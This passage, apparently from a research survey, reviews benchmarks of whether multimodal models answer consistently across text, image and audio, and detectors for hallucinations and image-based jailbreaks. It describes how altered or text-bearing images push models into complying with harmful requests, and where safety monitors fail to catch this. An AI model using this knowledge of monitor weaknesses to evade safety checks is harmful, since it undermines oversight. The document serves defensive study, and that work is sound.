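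A probe could more easily work without a second monitor if its alarms only steered the model towards a safe answer while it was still writing, as Alfano and colleagues propose. A harmless user who triggered a false alarm would then get a more cautious reply instead of a blocked account. If the system waited for a second monitor at that point, the harmful text could reach the user first.

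## Benchmarks of whether models answer alike across text, image and audio

Several benchmarks measure how often a model changes its answer when the same content is presented in another modality, which affects what a consistency check can catch. These benchmarks mostly cover text and images.

### Building a fair test

The simplest way to keep the content the same is to render a written question as an image of black text on a white background. Van Sprang and colleagues did this for REST (Render-Equivalence Stress Tests), using questions from MMLU (exams in many subjects), ARC (school science) and GSM-Symbolic (arithmetic word problems). Models may have seen those questions as text in training, which would favour the text version, so the researchers added SOEBENCH, 150 new puzzles with equations such as 2A + B = 15.

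To guard against misread text, REST requires a perfect transcript and leaves out questions that are longer than 800 characters or contain mathematical typesetting. The transcript requirement is an incomplete control because the model transcribes the image in one run and answers the question in another. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) adds two settings. In one, the model transcribes the image and solves the problem in a single run. In the other, the model receives its own transcript as a new text question. A model that succeeds with its transcript but fails with the picture can evidently read the picture well enough.

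van Sprang and colleagues call their consistency score, the share of questions with the same answer in every version, the render-equivalence rate. Two further measures take account of whether the answers are right:

cross-modality failure rate = questions right in some versions but not all / questions right in at least one version

max modal coverage = questions right in at least one version / all questions

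Suppose a model answers six multiple-choice questions as follows.

| Question | Right answer | Text | Image | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | B | B | B |
| 2 | D | D | D | D |
| 3 | A | A | C | A |
| 4 | C | B | B | B |
| 5 | A | D | D | D |
| 6 | B | A | C | A |

The answers to questions 1, 2, 4 and 5 stay the same, so the render-equivalence rate is 4/6, or 67%. The model is right at least once on questions 1, 2 and 3, so coverage is 50%. Of those three, it gets only question 3 wrong as an image, so the failure rate is 1/3, or 33%. Consistency is higher than coverage here because two of the four consistent answers are wrong.

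A consistency score depends partly on accuracy. A model that is right on 95% of questions in each of three versions can miss at most 15% of the questions in any version, so its answers must match across all three on at least 85%. A model that guesses among four options will give the same answer in all three versions about 6% of the time.

### Results from REST and REST+

van Sprang and colleagues tested 15 models. They asked all of them to work step by step, but turned extended reasoning off or down to its minimum in the closed models that had it. The table shows six of the models, on correctly transcribed questions only. REST+ is a harder version with more varied images.

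| Model | REST: same answer in every version | REST: right in some versions but not all | REST+: same answer in every version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 90.7% | 8.7% | 67.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.3% | 8.9% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 84.7% | 13.6% | 69.4% |
| InternVL3-14B | 78.4% | 19.6% | 72.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 54.3% | 40.3% | 63.8% |
| Phi-4 | 14.9% | 82.3% | 11.3% |

Misread characters explain little of the inconsistency on REST. Including the questions that models had transcribed wrongly lowered consistency by at most 1.6 points. Larger models weren't reliably more consistent. InternVL3's consistency rose from 78.4% with 14 billion parameters to 80.8% with 78 billion, but Qwen2.5-VL's fell from 84.7% with 32 billion to 83.7% with 72 billion.

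Most models did better with text, sometimes by a wide margin. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite solved 79.4% of the GSM-Symbolic problems as text and 50.5% as images. The researchers conclude that models are inherently better with text, but their results on the new puzzles only partly support this. Six of the 15 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, scored higher on the puzzles as images than as text. An operator therefore can't assume the text answer is right when the two differ.

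REST+ renders each of 1,085 MMLU questions as ten images. Nine combine three fonts with three resolutions (50, 100 and 200 dots per inch), and the tenth has coloured letters. Scores are mostly lower than on REST, partly because more versions have to agree. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scores higher only because REST+ leaves out the arithmetic problems and puzzles, where the model was least consistent.

Image resolution matters mainly because it affects how well models can read the text. Claude Haiku 4.5 transcribed 94% of the images perfectly at 200 dots per inch but only 57% at 50, and its consistency on all questions fell from 76% to 54%. On the images it could transcribe, its consistency was 77% at 200 dots per inch and 79% at 50. GPT-5-mini, however, lost 9 points at low resolution even on images it could read. van Sprang and colleagues conclude that higher resolution goes with higher consistency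 even when only the images a model could transcribe are counted, but between 50 and 200 dots per inch consistency rose in only nine of the 15 models and fell in the other six.

Fonts made little difference to accuracy. Colour seemed to matter more, but differences of about 5 points could easily be due to chance. Every model scored higher with at least one colour than with black letters. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, for example, scored 86.8% with red letters and 81.9% with black. Each question appeared in only one of six colours, so each colour covers only about 180 questions, and picking the best of six colours makes a chance difference of that size more likely.

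The number of tokens per image varies by model and often by resolution. At 50 dots per inch, Qwen2.5-VL-32B used just over 100 tokens per image, compared with 142 for the text version, and was 1.8 points more accurate with images than with text. No other open model did better with images while using fewer tokens for them than for text. The 7-billion-parameter version used the same number of image tokens but was 2.7 points less accurate with images than with text. InternVL3-14B, the most consistent model on REST+, used about ten times as many tokens for images as for text. More image tokens may help, but these models differ in many other ways.

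The problem also occurs with images other than pictures of text. In a smaller test with yes-or-no questions about chess positions, GPT-5-mini was right 96.4% of the time when given the position as text, 94.0% with a diagram and 61.5% with a photograph. The model's reported consistency of 77.5% must cover a different set of questions, because a 35-point difference in accuracy means that at least 35% of the answers differ.

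### Newer models and the effect of reasoning

The models in REST date from 2025 or earlier, and tests of newer ones mostly report accuracy in each modality instead of how often answers agree across modalities. The gap in accuracy between two modalities is only the minimum rate of disagreement. The true rate can be much higher, because questions a model gets right only as text offset those it gets right only as images.

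*Seeing Isn't Enough* (Lau, Nguyen and Low, 2026) rendered two text benchmarks as images: MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | MATH-500, text | MATH-500, image | GPQA Diamond, text | GPQA Diamond, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 95.9% | 93.8% | 82.0% | 77.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 96.7% | 94.0% | 76.1% | 66.0% |
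| Qwen3.6-27B | 97.0% | 94.2% | 73.9% | 65.6% |

The gap was larger on the harder questions. These figures include any errors from misreading, but for smaller models the researchers separated the two causes by also giving each model its own transcript:

text − image = (text − transcript) + (transcript − image)

On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy was 63.8% from text, 64.8% from its own transcript of the image and 58.3% directly from the image. The 5.5-point gap between text and image splits into −1.0 points between text and transcript and 6.5 points between transcript and image. Transcription therefore did not lower accuracy, and the whole loss came from working directly from the image.

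Lau and colleagues also report that Qwen3-VL-8B had transcribed the problem correctly in 92% of the cases where it answered a problem shown as an image incorrectly. That figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the model transcribed 97% of all the problems correctly and got about a quarter of them wrong even when they were given as text.

Other tests found less benefit from transcription. Van Sprang and colleagues told models to transcribe the image and then solve the problem in one run, with the image still in the input. Qwen2.5-VL-32B gained 10 points on the puzzles, but DeepSeek-VL2-Small lost 13 on MMLU. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) transcribed the images with separate text-recognition software. This didn't remove the gap, perhaps partly because of recognition errors, but using large, clean lettering in the images nearly removed it.

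*VLMs Read Aloud* (Shi, 2026) measures the read–use gap, which is a model's accuracy when answering from its own transcript of a passage minus its accuracy when answering from an image of that passage. Shi kept only the questions whose answer appeared word for word in the model's transcript. The gap was 10.7 points for Qwen3-VL-8B (66.4% from the transcript against 55.7% from the image), 3.6 for GPT-6.1 and zero for Gemini 4. The test of the two newest models, GPT-6.1 and Gemini 4, used at most 90 questions, so the gap for GPT-6.1 amounts to about three answers.

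Models with small gaps usually reason in words before they answer, and their reasoning tends to quote the text in the image. Shi tested whether this mattered by forcing two open reasoning models to start from an empty reasoning trace. The gap rose from 6.0 to 13.1 points in Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, and from −1.5 to 11.2 in GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking. Shortened traces kept most of the benefit if they still contained the answer, and none otherwise. An operator who turns off reasoning to save money may therefore get answers that depend more on the modality. The closed models in REST might also have been more consistent with extended reasoning turned on.

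### Gaps between audio, vision and text

Keeping the content the same is harder with sounds and photographs. *XModBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) contains 10,220 multiple-choice items built from matching text, sound and images or video. An item might use the words "dog barking", a recording of a bark and a picture of a barking dog. Each item produces six questions, one for each way of putting the question in one modality and the four options in another, which makes 61,320 in total. The tasks range from recognising instruments to judging which way a vehicle is moving.

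| Question and options | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen2.5-Omni | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision question, text options | 88.6% | 76.3% | 95.6% |
| Text question, vision options | 79.8% | 59.6% | 91.8% |
| Audio question, text options | 71.0% | 62.0% | 92.4% |
| Text question, audio options | 64.4% | 55.4% | 91.1% |
| Vision question, audio options | 60.8% | 50.5% | 86.4% |
| Audio question, vision options | 58.9% | 48.0% | 91.5% |

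To compare two modalities, Wang and colleagues swap one for the other while the third stays fixed. Replacing text with audio, with vision on the other side, gives this for Gemini 2.5 Pro:

(60.8 − 88.6) + (58.9 − 79.8) = −48.7

The paper reports this as a disparity of −49, which is the sum of two gaps, so the model loses about 24 points on average when audio replaces text. By the same calculation, it loses about 17 points when audio replaces vision and about 8 when vision replaces text. People lose about 5 points when audio replaces text, so the sounds are somewhat harder to recognise, but this explains only a small part of the model's loss.

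Scores also depend on whether the question or the options are visual. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 8.8 points higher with a visual question and text options than with a text question and visual options, and Qwen2.5-Omni scored almost 17 points higher. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because training data mostly use text as the output. The number of pictures may also contribute, because a model has to recognise one picture when the question is visual and four when the options are. People also scored 3.8 points higher with text options.

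These scores don't show how often a model changes its answer to the same item, because they are averages for each direction. The content is also less closely matched than in REST. The label "dog barking" names the sound that a listener has to recognize in the recording, so XModBench measures recognition as well as consistency. The strongest model in these results, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is several generations old, and the gaps in current models may be smaller.

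### Repeated tries within one modality

A model may answer text and an image differently for reasons unrelated to modality, because many models also change their answers when they get the same prompt twice. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures this other kind of consistency. The benchmark has 136 families of four closely related prompts on tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. All four prompts in a family use the same modality, so the benchmark does not test agreement between modalities.

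The researchers ran each prompt six times. If c of the six answers are right, the chance that four of them picked at random are all right is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from n. A family's score is the product of this value for its four prompts. Suppose a model answers three of the prompts correctly every time and the fourth five times out of six. Its accuracy is 23/24, or 96%, but the fourth prompt scores 5/15, so the family scores only 33%.

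GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, with 97.8% accuracy on single tries and a family score of 92.4%. Gemini 4 Neon had 96.8% and 85.8%, and Claude Fable 5.2 had 93.4% and 73.7%. Models probably fail less often on everyday questions than these scores suggest, because the researchers chose prompts that at least one earlier model had failed.

Nine leading models had family scores of 83% to 97% on text-only prompts and 64% to 89% on prompts with images, though the tasks differ, so this isn't a direct comparison of modalities. Visual perception errors accounted for about 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning did little to fix them. Raising the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high increased its family score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and algorithmic tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks. This fits Shi's finding that transcripts help when an image contains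 text and can hurt when the evidence is purely pictorial, since reasoning in words can recover text from an image but may not correct a miscount.

Measuring cross-modal consistency requires knowing how much a model's answers vary within a single modality. If a model randomly gets a question wrong one time in six, two identical text runs will produce one right and one wrong answer 28% of the time (2 × 5/6 × 1/6). Comparing its text and image answers would then show many disagreements even if modality had no effect. REST reduces this problem by setting the models' temperature to zero, but couldn't do so for GPT-5-mini, so chance may account for some of that model's inconsistency.

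Repeating a prompt also misses many errors. Kelly and colleagues found that about half of the shortfall in family scores came from prompts that a model got wrong on all six tries.

### Explanations from inside the model

One proposed explanation is that a model represents text and images with the same meaning too differently. van Sprang and colleagues tested this on open models with 1,000 photographs, the word for what each one showed, and a picture of that word. They averaged the activations over the tokens of each input and compared the averages using cosine similarity:

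sim(I, T) = (i · t) / (‖i‖ ‖t‖)

where i and t are the average vectors for an image and a text. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A model's score was the share of images whose most similar text was the matching one, at whichever layer did best. Models with higher scores were also more consistent on REST.

This evidence is correlational. Models that did well on MMMU, a general test of multimodal ability, were usually more consistent, so general ability may explain both the more similar representations and the more consistent answers. Researchers could test for causation by training a model to make its representations more similar and then checking whether its consistency improved, but they leave that to future work.

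Lau and colleagues showed that training can narrow the gap. They collected mathematics problems that a model had solved as text but not as images, and trained it on the image versions. Fine-tuning InternVL3.5-1B, a small open model, on such problems raised its accuracy on the image version of MATH-500 from 37.3% to 43.9%. Training changes many things at once, so this improvement alone doesn't show that dissimilar representations caused the original errors.

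Shi proposes a more specific explanation based on timing. Shi blocked attention from the question and answer to the image one layer at a time, and found that Qwen3-VL-8B takes information from the image in layers 14 to 30 of 36. The words in the image only become decodable from layer 24, by which point the model has already taken about 81% of that information. Blocking attention is a causal test of when the model uses the image, but the claim that this timing causes the wrong answers is still an inference.

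*Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models*, by Cho and Park, tests the causes of inconsistency more directly. The researchers gave three omni models items from XModBench, once as audio and once as an image, with the same four text options. They trained a probe that used three directions in the activations to predict which option the model was about to choose. A second probe used the remaining directions to predict whether the audio and image answers would differ. Its balanced accuracy was 0.64 to 0.72 (guessing scores 0.5), and most of the useful signal lay in two directions.

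Cho and Park then changed the activations along each set of directions. Large changes along the answer directions altered 83% to 100% of the models' choices. Changes along the directions that predicted disagreement had no more effect than changes along random ones. As with phrase boundaries in BERT, a probe could find information that the model apparently did not use.

In another test, they took items where the audio and image answers agreed and changed the answer directions for only one modality. This produced disagreement on 77% to 100% of the items, compared with 5% to 25% when they made the same change for both. The result shows that divergence between a model's internal representations of the answer causes its answers to diverge, but it doesn't explain why those representations diverge in ordinary use.

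The disagreement probe also wouldn't save an operator any work, because it needs activations from both the audio run and the image run, and by then the operator can compare the two answers.

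## Experiments that flag errors and unsafe content in multimodal models

A benchmark can show that a model often changes its answer between text and images, but an operator also needs to know whether a disagreement, or a signal in the activations, means that a particular reply is wrong or unsafe. Researchers have mostly studied this in vision-language models, which take images and text and reply in text. Some detectors vary the input and compare the answers, and others read the model's activations as it processes the original input.

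### An invented plant and a shared mistake

In an example from *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025), a model's description of a photograph includes a potted plant that isn't there. The researchers turn the claim into a short question, "Is there a potted plant in the image?", and the same model answers "No". A monitor can use this contradiction to flag the plant. The researchers checked 100 short questions by hand for each of two open-weight vision-language models, both LLaVA models, and found that such contradictions reliably indicated invented content.

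The check misses an error when the model makes it on both versions of the input. Suppose a user photographs a timetable that shows a train leaving at 23:40 and arriving at 00:25, and asks how long the journey takes. The model answers "85 minutes". The operator sends a typed copy of the timetable, and the model again answers "85 minutes", though the right answer is 45. The model reads the times correctly in both versions but makes the same error subtracting across midnight, so the answers agree and the check does not flag the error.

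### Blurred pictures and reworded questions

Zhang, Zhang and Zheng (2024), in *VL-Uncertainty*, change the input in ways that should not change the answer. They blur the image to five different degrees and have a small language model reword the question five times. They then pair each blurred image with a reworded question, collect the five answers and group those that mean the same thing. The uncertainty score is the entropy of the groups:

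U = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

where p(c) is the share of answers in group c. If all five answers agree, U is 0. If two answers are "umbrella", two are "walking stick" and one is "bat", U is 1.05 with natural logarithms. The monitor flags the original answer when U is above 1.

With that threshold, the monitor can never flag an answer to a yes-or-no question. The most even split of five answers between two groups is three to two, which gives a score of 0.67 (or 0.97 with base-2 logarithms). An operator would need a lower threshold for these questions.

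The baseline was semantic entropy, which samples several answers to the unchanged input. On MM-Vet, a set of 218 open-ended questions about images, VL-Uncertainty classified more answers correctly for all ten models, by 0.9 to 11 percentage points. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, it classified 82.1% of the answers correctly, compared with 72.5% for semantic entropy, a difference of 21 questions. Some of that advantage probably comes from tuning, because Zhang and colleagues compared settings on the same model and benchmark, and accuracy was only 74% to 76% at the other blur strengths they tried.

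These experiments report accuracy but not the false positive rate, which makes the results hard to interpret when most answers are wrong. On a 60-question benchmark, VL-Uncertainty was 83.3% accurate in judging LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers, while GAVIE, a baseline in which another model grades the answers, was 15% accurate. Reversing every GAVIE verdict would give 85%, more than VL-Uncertainty. An operator can't tell from these figures how many correct answers the monitor would flag.

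The method needs five extra runs of the model, five rewordings and up to ten comparisons between pairs of answers. *HEDGE* (2025), a later consistency method, notes that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers, so 20 answers would need up to 190. It offers an alternative that needs less computation and groups answers by the similarity of their vectors.

A single score can also miss errors that repeat under one kind of change but not another. In *UHP Detection*, Ezzati, Rezaee and colleagues (2026) give examples of a wrong answer that stays consistent and a correct one that changes. For yes-or-no questions, they therefore test the model on a statement and its negation, such as "There is a cat in the image" and "There is no cat in the image". They pair each statement with several altered images, and several rewordings of it with the original image, which gives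 four groups of true-or-false answers.

For each group of answers, the researchers calculate how often the answers fit the model's original answer (QA) and how often pairs of answers within the group match (PA). They also calculate the difference in QA between each pair of groups. Suppose the model first answers that there is a cat. When shown five altered images, it accepts "There is a cat" every time, so QA is 1 and the model looks consistent. But it also accepts "There is no cat" for four of the five images. Only one of those five answers fits the original, so QA is 0.2, and the difference of 0.8 between the two groups reveals the contradiction.

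The eight scores within groups and six differences between groups go into a small classifier trained on labelled answers. On AMBER, a benchmark for invented visual content, its AUROC was up to 18.7 points higher than that of the best earlier method that uses only outputs. With five versions in each group, the method would need 20 runs, many more than the original question needs. A model that always detects a nonexistent cat will accept the first statement and reject the second, so its answers will still look consistent.

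### Checks for tampered images and unsafe requests

Other checks look for malicious inputs. In *JailGuard*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) make eight altered copies of each input, with images rotated, blurred or reduced to fewer colours. They expect a small change to a malicious input to make the model refuse, while answers to an ordinary request should stay much the same. JailGuard turns the answers into vectors and raises an alarm when the vectors differ too much.

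On 400 malicious and 600 harmless image inputs to MiniGPT-4, an open vision-language model, JailGuard had a recall of 88.25% and a precision of 74%. That means it flagged 353 of the malicious inputs and 124 of the harmless ones, a false positive rate of 21%. The best baseline, which asked the model itself whether the input was harmful, caught only 34% of the malicious inputs. But its false positive rate was about 5%, so part of JailGuard's higher recall comes from flagging more inputs overall. The researchers also chose JailGuard's threshold using 70% of the data they later tested it on.

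If 1 image input in 10,000 were malicious, JailGuard would raise more than 2,300 false alarms for every correct one. Some false alarms come from requests with many good answers, such as a request for names for a friendly chat group. The suggestions differ each time, and JailGuard can mistake that variation for a sign of an attack.

CIDER, a detector by Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modality Information Check for Detecting Jailbreaking in Multimodal Large Language Models*, compares the image with the user's text instead of comparing answers. It looks for images that someone has altered to make a model comply with a harmful request. Xu and colleagues found that such images resemble the request more closely than ordinary images do, and that removing noise from them reduces the resemblance. CIDER flags an image if

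sim(text, image) − sim(text, cleaned image) > τ

where sim is the cosine similarity between the vectors for the text and the image, and τ is the threshold. With τ set so that 95% of clean images would pass, CIDER detected 79.7% of the altered images and added about one second per input. In the same tests, JailGuard took eight to nine times as long as running the model alone.

The 5% false positive rate apparently did not hold for ordinary questions. CIDER reduced the models' performance on MM-Vet by about 30%, far more than refusing 5% of the questions would explain. The researchers had set the threshold on clean images paired with unrelated harmful requests. Ordinary users usually ask about what is in the picture, so removing detail from the picture may make it less similar to the question and trigger a false alarm.

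*MirrorCheck* (Fares, Ziu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for detecting images altered to make a model describe them wrongly. An image generator draws a new picture from the model's caption, and the method measures how similar the new picture is to the original. A wrong caption should produce a very different picture, but so can a correct caption that leaves out most of the scene.

| Check | Detection | False positives | Added cost |
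|---|---|---|---|
| JailGuard | 88% of malicious image inputs | 21% | Eight runs of the model |
| CIDER | 80% of altered images | 5% in calibration, probably much higher on ordinary questions | About 1 second |
| MirrorCheck | 67% to 99% accuracy, depending on the model and attack | Not reported separately | About 15 seconds, or 1.2 with faster image generation |

Fares and colleagues measured MirrorCheck's accuracy on tests in which half the images were altered. It did best on BLIP-2, with 99% on one attack, compared with 77% for CIDER and 80% for JailGuard. On MiniGPT-4, however, MirrorCheck scored 67% and the other two 85%. The pictures it generated from MiniGPT-4's captions were less similar to the input images even when those images were clean, so clean and altered images differed less in similarity. Operators therefore can't choose a check based on its results on a different model.

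### Why a consistent model can still be harmful

A consistency check misses a harmful request if the model complies with every version of it. JailGuard has this weakness because it relies on the model refusing at least some of the altered copies. When Xu and colleagues tested it on the same attacks with different models, it detected 94% of them with GPT-4V, which has strong safety training, but only 32% with InstructBLIP. Zhang and colleagues found that some of the attacks JailGuard missed were borderline requests that the model treated as harmless.

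Comparing a model's responses to text and image inputs works best when the model is safe with at least one of them. *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) reports how often three models complied with harmful requests presented as text or inside images. The experiment used 100 test cases and included a safety reminder in the prompt.

| Model | Complied with text | Complied with images |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CoT | 0.0% | 51.5% |
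| MiMo-VL-7B-RL | 2.0% | 21.0% |
| R1-OneVision | 25.3% | 39.2% |

LLaVA-CoT refused every text request, so comparing its responses to the text and image versions could expose every harmful answer it gave to an image. The same comparison could miss many of R1-OneVision's harmful answers. If R1-OneVision complied with the image version of every request it had answered as text, the comparison would flag only 13.9% of requests and miss the 25.3% where it complied both times.

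### Reading signs of refusal from activations

A model's activations can contain signs that a request is harmful even when the model answers it. *HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) looks for these signs without training a probe. The researchers list words that are common in refusals, such as "sorry" and "illegal". At each layer, they convert the activation at the last input token into a score for every word in the model's vocabulary. They calculate F_l, the cosine similarity between the word scores at layer l and a vector with a 1 for each refusal word and a 0 for every other word. A high F_l means that the activation at layer l tends towards a refusal.

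To choose layers, the method averages F_l over six unsafe and six safe example prompts and keeps the range of layers where the difference between the two averages is larger than at the final layer. For a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model, these were layers 16 to 29. The monitor then computes the area under the curve of F_l across these layers and flags requests that score above a threshold, without an extra run of the model.

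The refusal signal tended to peak at a later layer when a harmful request included an image, and the later it peaked, the more often the model complied. A monitor that reads a layer chosen using only text requests could therefore be reading a layer before the signal peaks.

*AEGIS* (2026) trained a linear probe at each layer of a model to distinguish harmless spoken requests from harmful ones that the model had answered. It found a consistent gap between how well the probes could detect the risk and how strongly the model leaned towards refusing. A probe might therefore catch a harmful request that a consistency check would miss because the model answers it in every modality. However, only the harmful recordings came from successful attacks, so the probes may partly detect traces of the attacks.

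### Comparing activations with consistency checks

Jiang and colleagues compared HiddenDetect with the three input checks on the same unsafe requests. The table gives AUROCs for two models on the test sets that include images.

| Method | LLaVA, MM-SafetyBench | LLaVA, requests written in images | Qwen-VL, MM-SafetyBench | Qwen-VL, requests written in images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 0.997 | 0.846 | 0.910 | 0.764 |
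| MirrorCheck | 0.860 | 0.725 | 0.776 | 0.660 |
| JailGuard | 0.859 | 0.715 | 0.772 | 0.655 |
| CIDER | 0.850 | 0.713 | 0.764 | 0.650 |
| GPT-4V as a judge | 0.854 | 0.721 | 0.771 | 0.645 |

HiddenDetect ranked the requests best in every case, but the test favoured it because CIDER and MirrorCheck look for altered images, and many of the unsafe images in the test were unaltered ones containing harmful text or pictures. The safe examples came from MM-Vet and the unsafe ones from other collections, so a detector could also score higher by picking up differences in style. The researchers don't report recall at a fixed false positive rate, so it is unclear how many unsafe requests HiddenDetect would catch at a threshold an operator could use.

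Later detectors score almost perfectly on this kind of test. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports an AUROC of at least 0.9997 on each of five attack types against LLaVA. An adapted version of an older detector scored 1.000 on one of these attacks but 0.056 on another, which means it almost always rated harmless inputs as more suspicious than the attacks. A detector's perfect score on one attack is therefore weak evidence that it will detect others.

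For invented visual content, Ezzati and colleagues report the opposite result. On two benchmarks and three models, their four-group consistency check beat detectors that read a model's internals. They trained their classifier on labelled answers, which may explain some of its lead. In both comparisons, the researchers' own method won. The tasks also differ. A model may repeatedly comply with a harmful request it recognises, while a guess about a blurry object is more likely to change when the question changes.

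### Invented objects and the position of a word

Detectors that read internal signals can also score well without using the image. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, tested seven detectors of invented objects on captions that six open models wrote for 5,000 photographs. They added a baseline that ignores the image and the activations, and scores each object only by how late it first appears in the caption.

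An object's position in the caption, divided by the caption's length, detected invented objects with an average AUROC of 0.805. The best detector scored 0.813, and the best one that used only the model's output probabilities scored 0.719. Models tend to mention large, obvious objects first and small, uncertain ones later, so objects mentioned later are more likely to be invented.

To test whether the detectors depended on position, the researchers deleted the sentences before an object and measured how far its score fell. This also removed information about the scene, so in a second test they replaced those sentences with text unrelated to the image, which kept the object in about the same position. Comparing the two changes showed how much of the drop came from position alone. The last column below is for LLaVA-1.5-13B.

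| Detector | Signal | Average AUROC | Share of the drop due to position |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAR | Attention from the word to the image | 0.813 | 93% |
| PAS | Attention from the word to earlier words in the caption | 0.812 | 98% |
| GLSim | Similarity of the word's activation to the image and prompt | 0.795 | 67% |
| Contextual Lens | Similarity of the word's activation to parts of the image | 0.732 | 20% |

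A fifth detector, Internal Confidence, uses only the activations for the image, so the word's position has no effect on it. Its average AUROC was 0.762.

Chen and colleagues then gave the model a blank grey image while keeping the original caption. A detector that uses the image should do much worse, because none of the objects are visible. SVAR and PAS barely changed on LLaVA-1.5-13B, while Internal Confidence fell to chance or below. When the researchers asked the model to describe the smallest and least obvious objects first, invented objects appeared earlier, and SVAR and PAS fell to near chance. An operator could cause the same drop by changing the prompt.

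A word's position is still useful evidence if the detector can weigh it separately. *HaloProbe* (2026) uses one small network for the model's signals and another for the word's position and how often it has appeared. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, it beat the previous best detector by more than 3 points of AUROC, but that doesn't show that it would work with a prompt that changes the usual order of objects.

There is less evidence for audio. *Beyond Transcription* (2025) trained linear probes on Qwen2-Audio to separate recordings that the model transcribed perfectly from those it transcribed worst. The best accuracy, reached at layer 22 in both cases, was 70.2% on one dataset and 83.6% on another. Each test used little more than a hundred recordings. Because the tests left out recordings with only a few mistakes, the task was easier than it would be in use.

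*From Attention to Semantics* (2026) tests a detector for sounds that a model invents when it describes a recording, such as a dog bark that isn't there. The detector checks whether the part of the audio that the model attended to supports the sound it named. The researchers report results per sound and per recording. An operator who flags whole recordings needs the per-recording results, because a long description gives the detector more chances to raise a false alarm.

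### Combining the two methods

Internal signals and checks on a model's answers can catch different errors. To test how much the signals add to one another, Chen and colleagues trained logistic regressions on progressively more of the detectors' scores. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises precision across all levels of recall. A random detector would score about 0.23 on this task because about 23% of the mentioned objects were invented.

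For LLaVA-1.5-13B, position alone scored about 0.51. Adding the two attention detectors raised this only to 0.53, as expected, since they mostly follow position. The two similarity detectors raised it to 0.61, and Internal Confidence raised it to 0.66. Adding two scores based only on the model's output probabilities raised it to 0.71, even though they were weak on their own. The operator gets these probabilities without running the model again.

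*CLOSE* (2026) combines a model's activations with its answer to a direct question. After the model mentions an object, the system prompts it to say whether the object is in the image and records the probability of "yes". The researchers grouped mentions with similar probabilities and tested whether activations could still separate real objects from invented ones. Within a group, the probability of "yes" alone had an AUROC of 0.50–0.77, and adding activations raised the range to 0.65–0.86.

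These figures understate how well the direct question works, because each group contains only cases where the model gave nearly the same answer. But they do show that the activations contain information the answer leaves out. The activation scorer needed no human labels, learning instead from labels generated automatically from four other signals. It reached 90% to 94% of the performance of a probe trained on real labels.

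*Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) combines two kinds of evidence in one small classifier. The first is how much the model's attention changes from each layer to the next, which gives 31 numbers for a 32-layer model. The second is how the probability of the answer changes when the image is masked. If the model reports a cup and the probability of that answer stays the same without the image, the cup probably came from patterns the model learned about similar scenes.

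A probe can also look for disagreement between inputs. *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (2025) trained a probe to detect whether an image and its caption matched. The probe also worked on object classes missing from its training data, especially when it read the middle layers. Such a probe could flag a mismatched caption in a single run, but it wouldn't reveal a false claim that the image and caption share.

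### From text to images and speech

Developers have many more labelled text requests than labelled images or recordings, so they would like to train a probe on text and use it on images and audio too. This works only if a harmful request produces similar activations in each form. *OMNIGUARD* (2025) looks for activations that are similar across languages and modalities and trains a classifier on them. It reports accurate detection of harmful prompts in text, images and audio, though its accuracy depends on how well the underlying model aligns these modalities.

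*Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026) also reports that a safety signal developed for text models transferred to three vision-language models, where it still separated harmful from harmless outputs when requests included images.

Speech tests need particular care because a model may in effect transcribe the recording and then process the words as text. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) provides 588 pairs of spoken requests, one harmful and one harmless, all read by one synthetic voice. One pair matches a request to write malware with a question about how security teams contain it. Because both requests in a pair are on the same subject, a probe can't score well by detecting the topic.

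The recordings are word-for-word readings of text, so a probe could do well on them using only the transcribed words. Good results therefore wouldn't show that it can detect harm in a tone of voice or a background sound. The harmless requests also follow templates while the harmful ones do not, so the probe could tell them apart by recognizing the templates.

Transfer is harder when the harm lies in the combination of words and picture. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) paired the same unsafe image with two requests that had the same purpose, one openly harmful and one harmless-sounding. In Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B, the activations leaned much more strongly towards refusal when the wording was openly harmful. A text-trained probe that reads this direction could therefore miss the harmless-sounding request.

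*SGM* (2025) found a different problem, in an intervention rather than a monitor. The researchers tested LLaVA-1.5-7B with a method that suppresses harmful output by adjusting neurons, using settings learned from text alone. On requests with images, the method suppressed answers too strongly and tended to cut them short. Settings learned from images and text together worked better.

An image can also change a model's behaviour when it contains no information. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that adding a plain white picture changed how often models refused the same requests. It tested 1,319 harmless requests that sound risky and 655 harmful ones, with and without the picture. It also tested adding neutral text instead, to check whether a longer input alone caused any shift.

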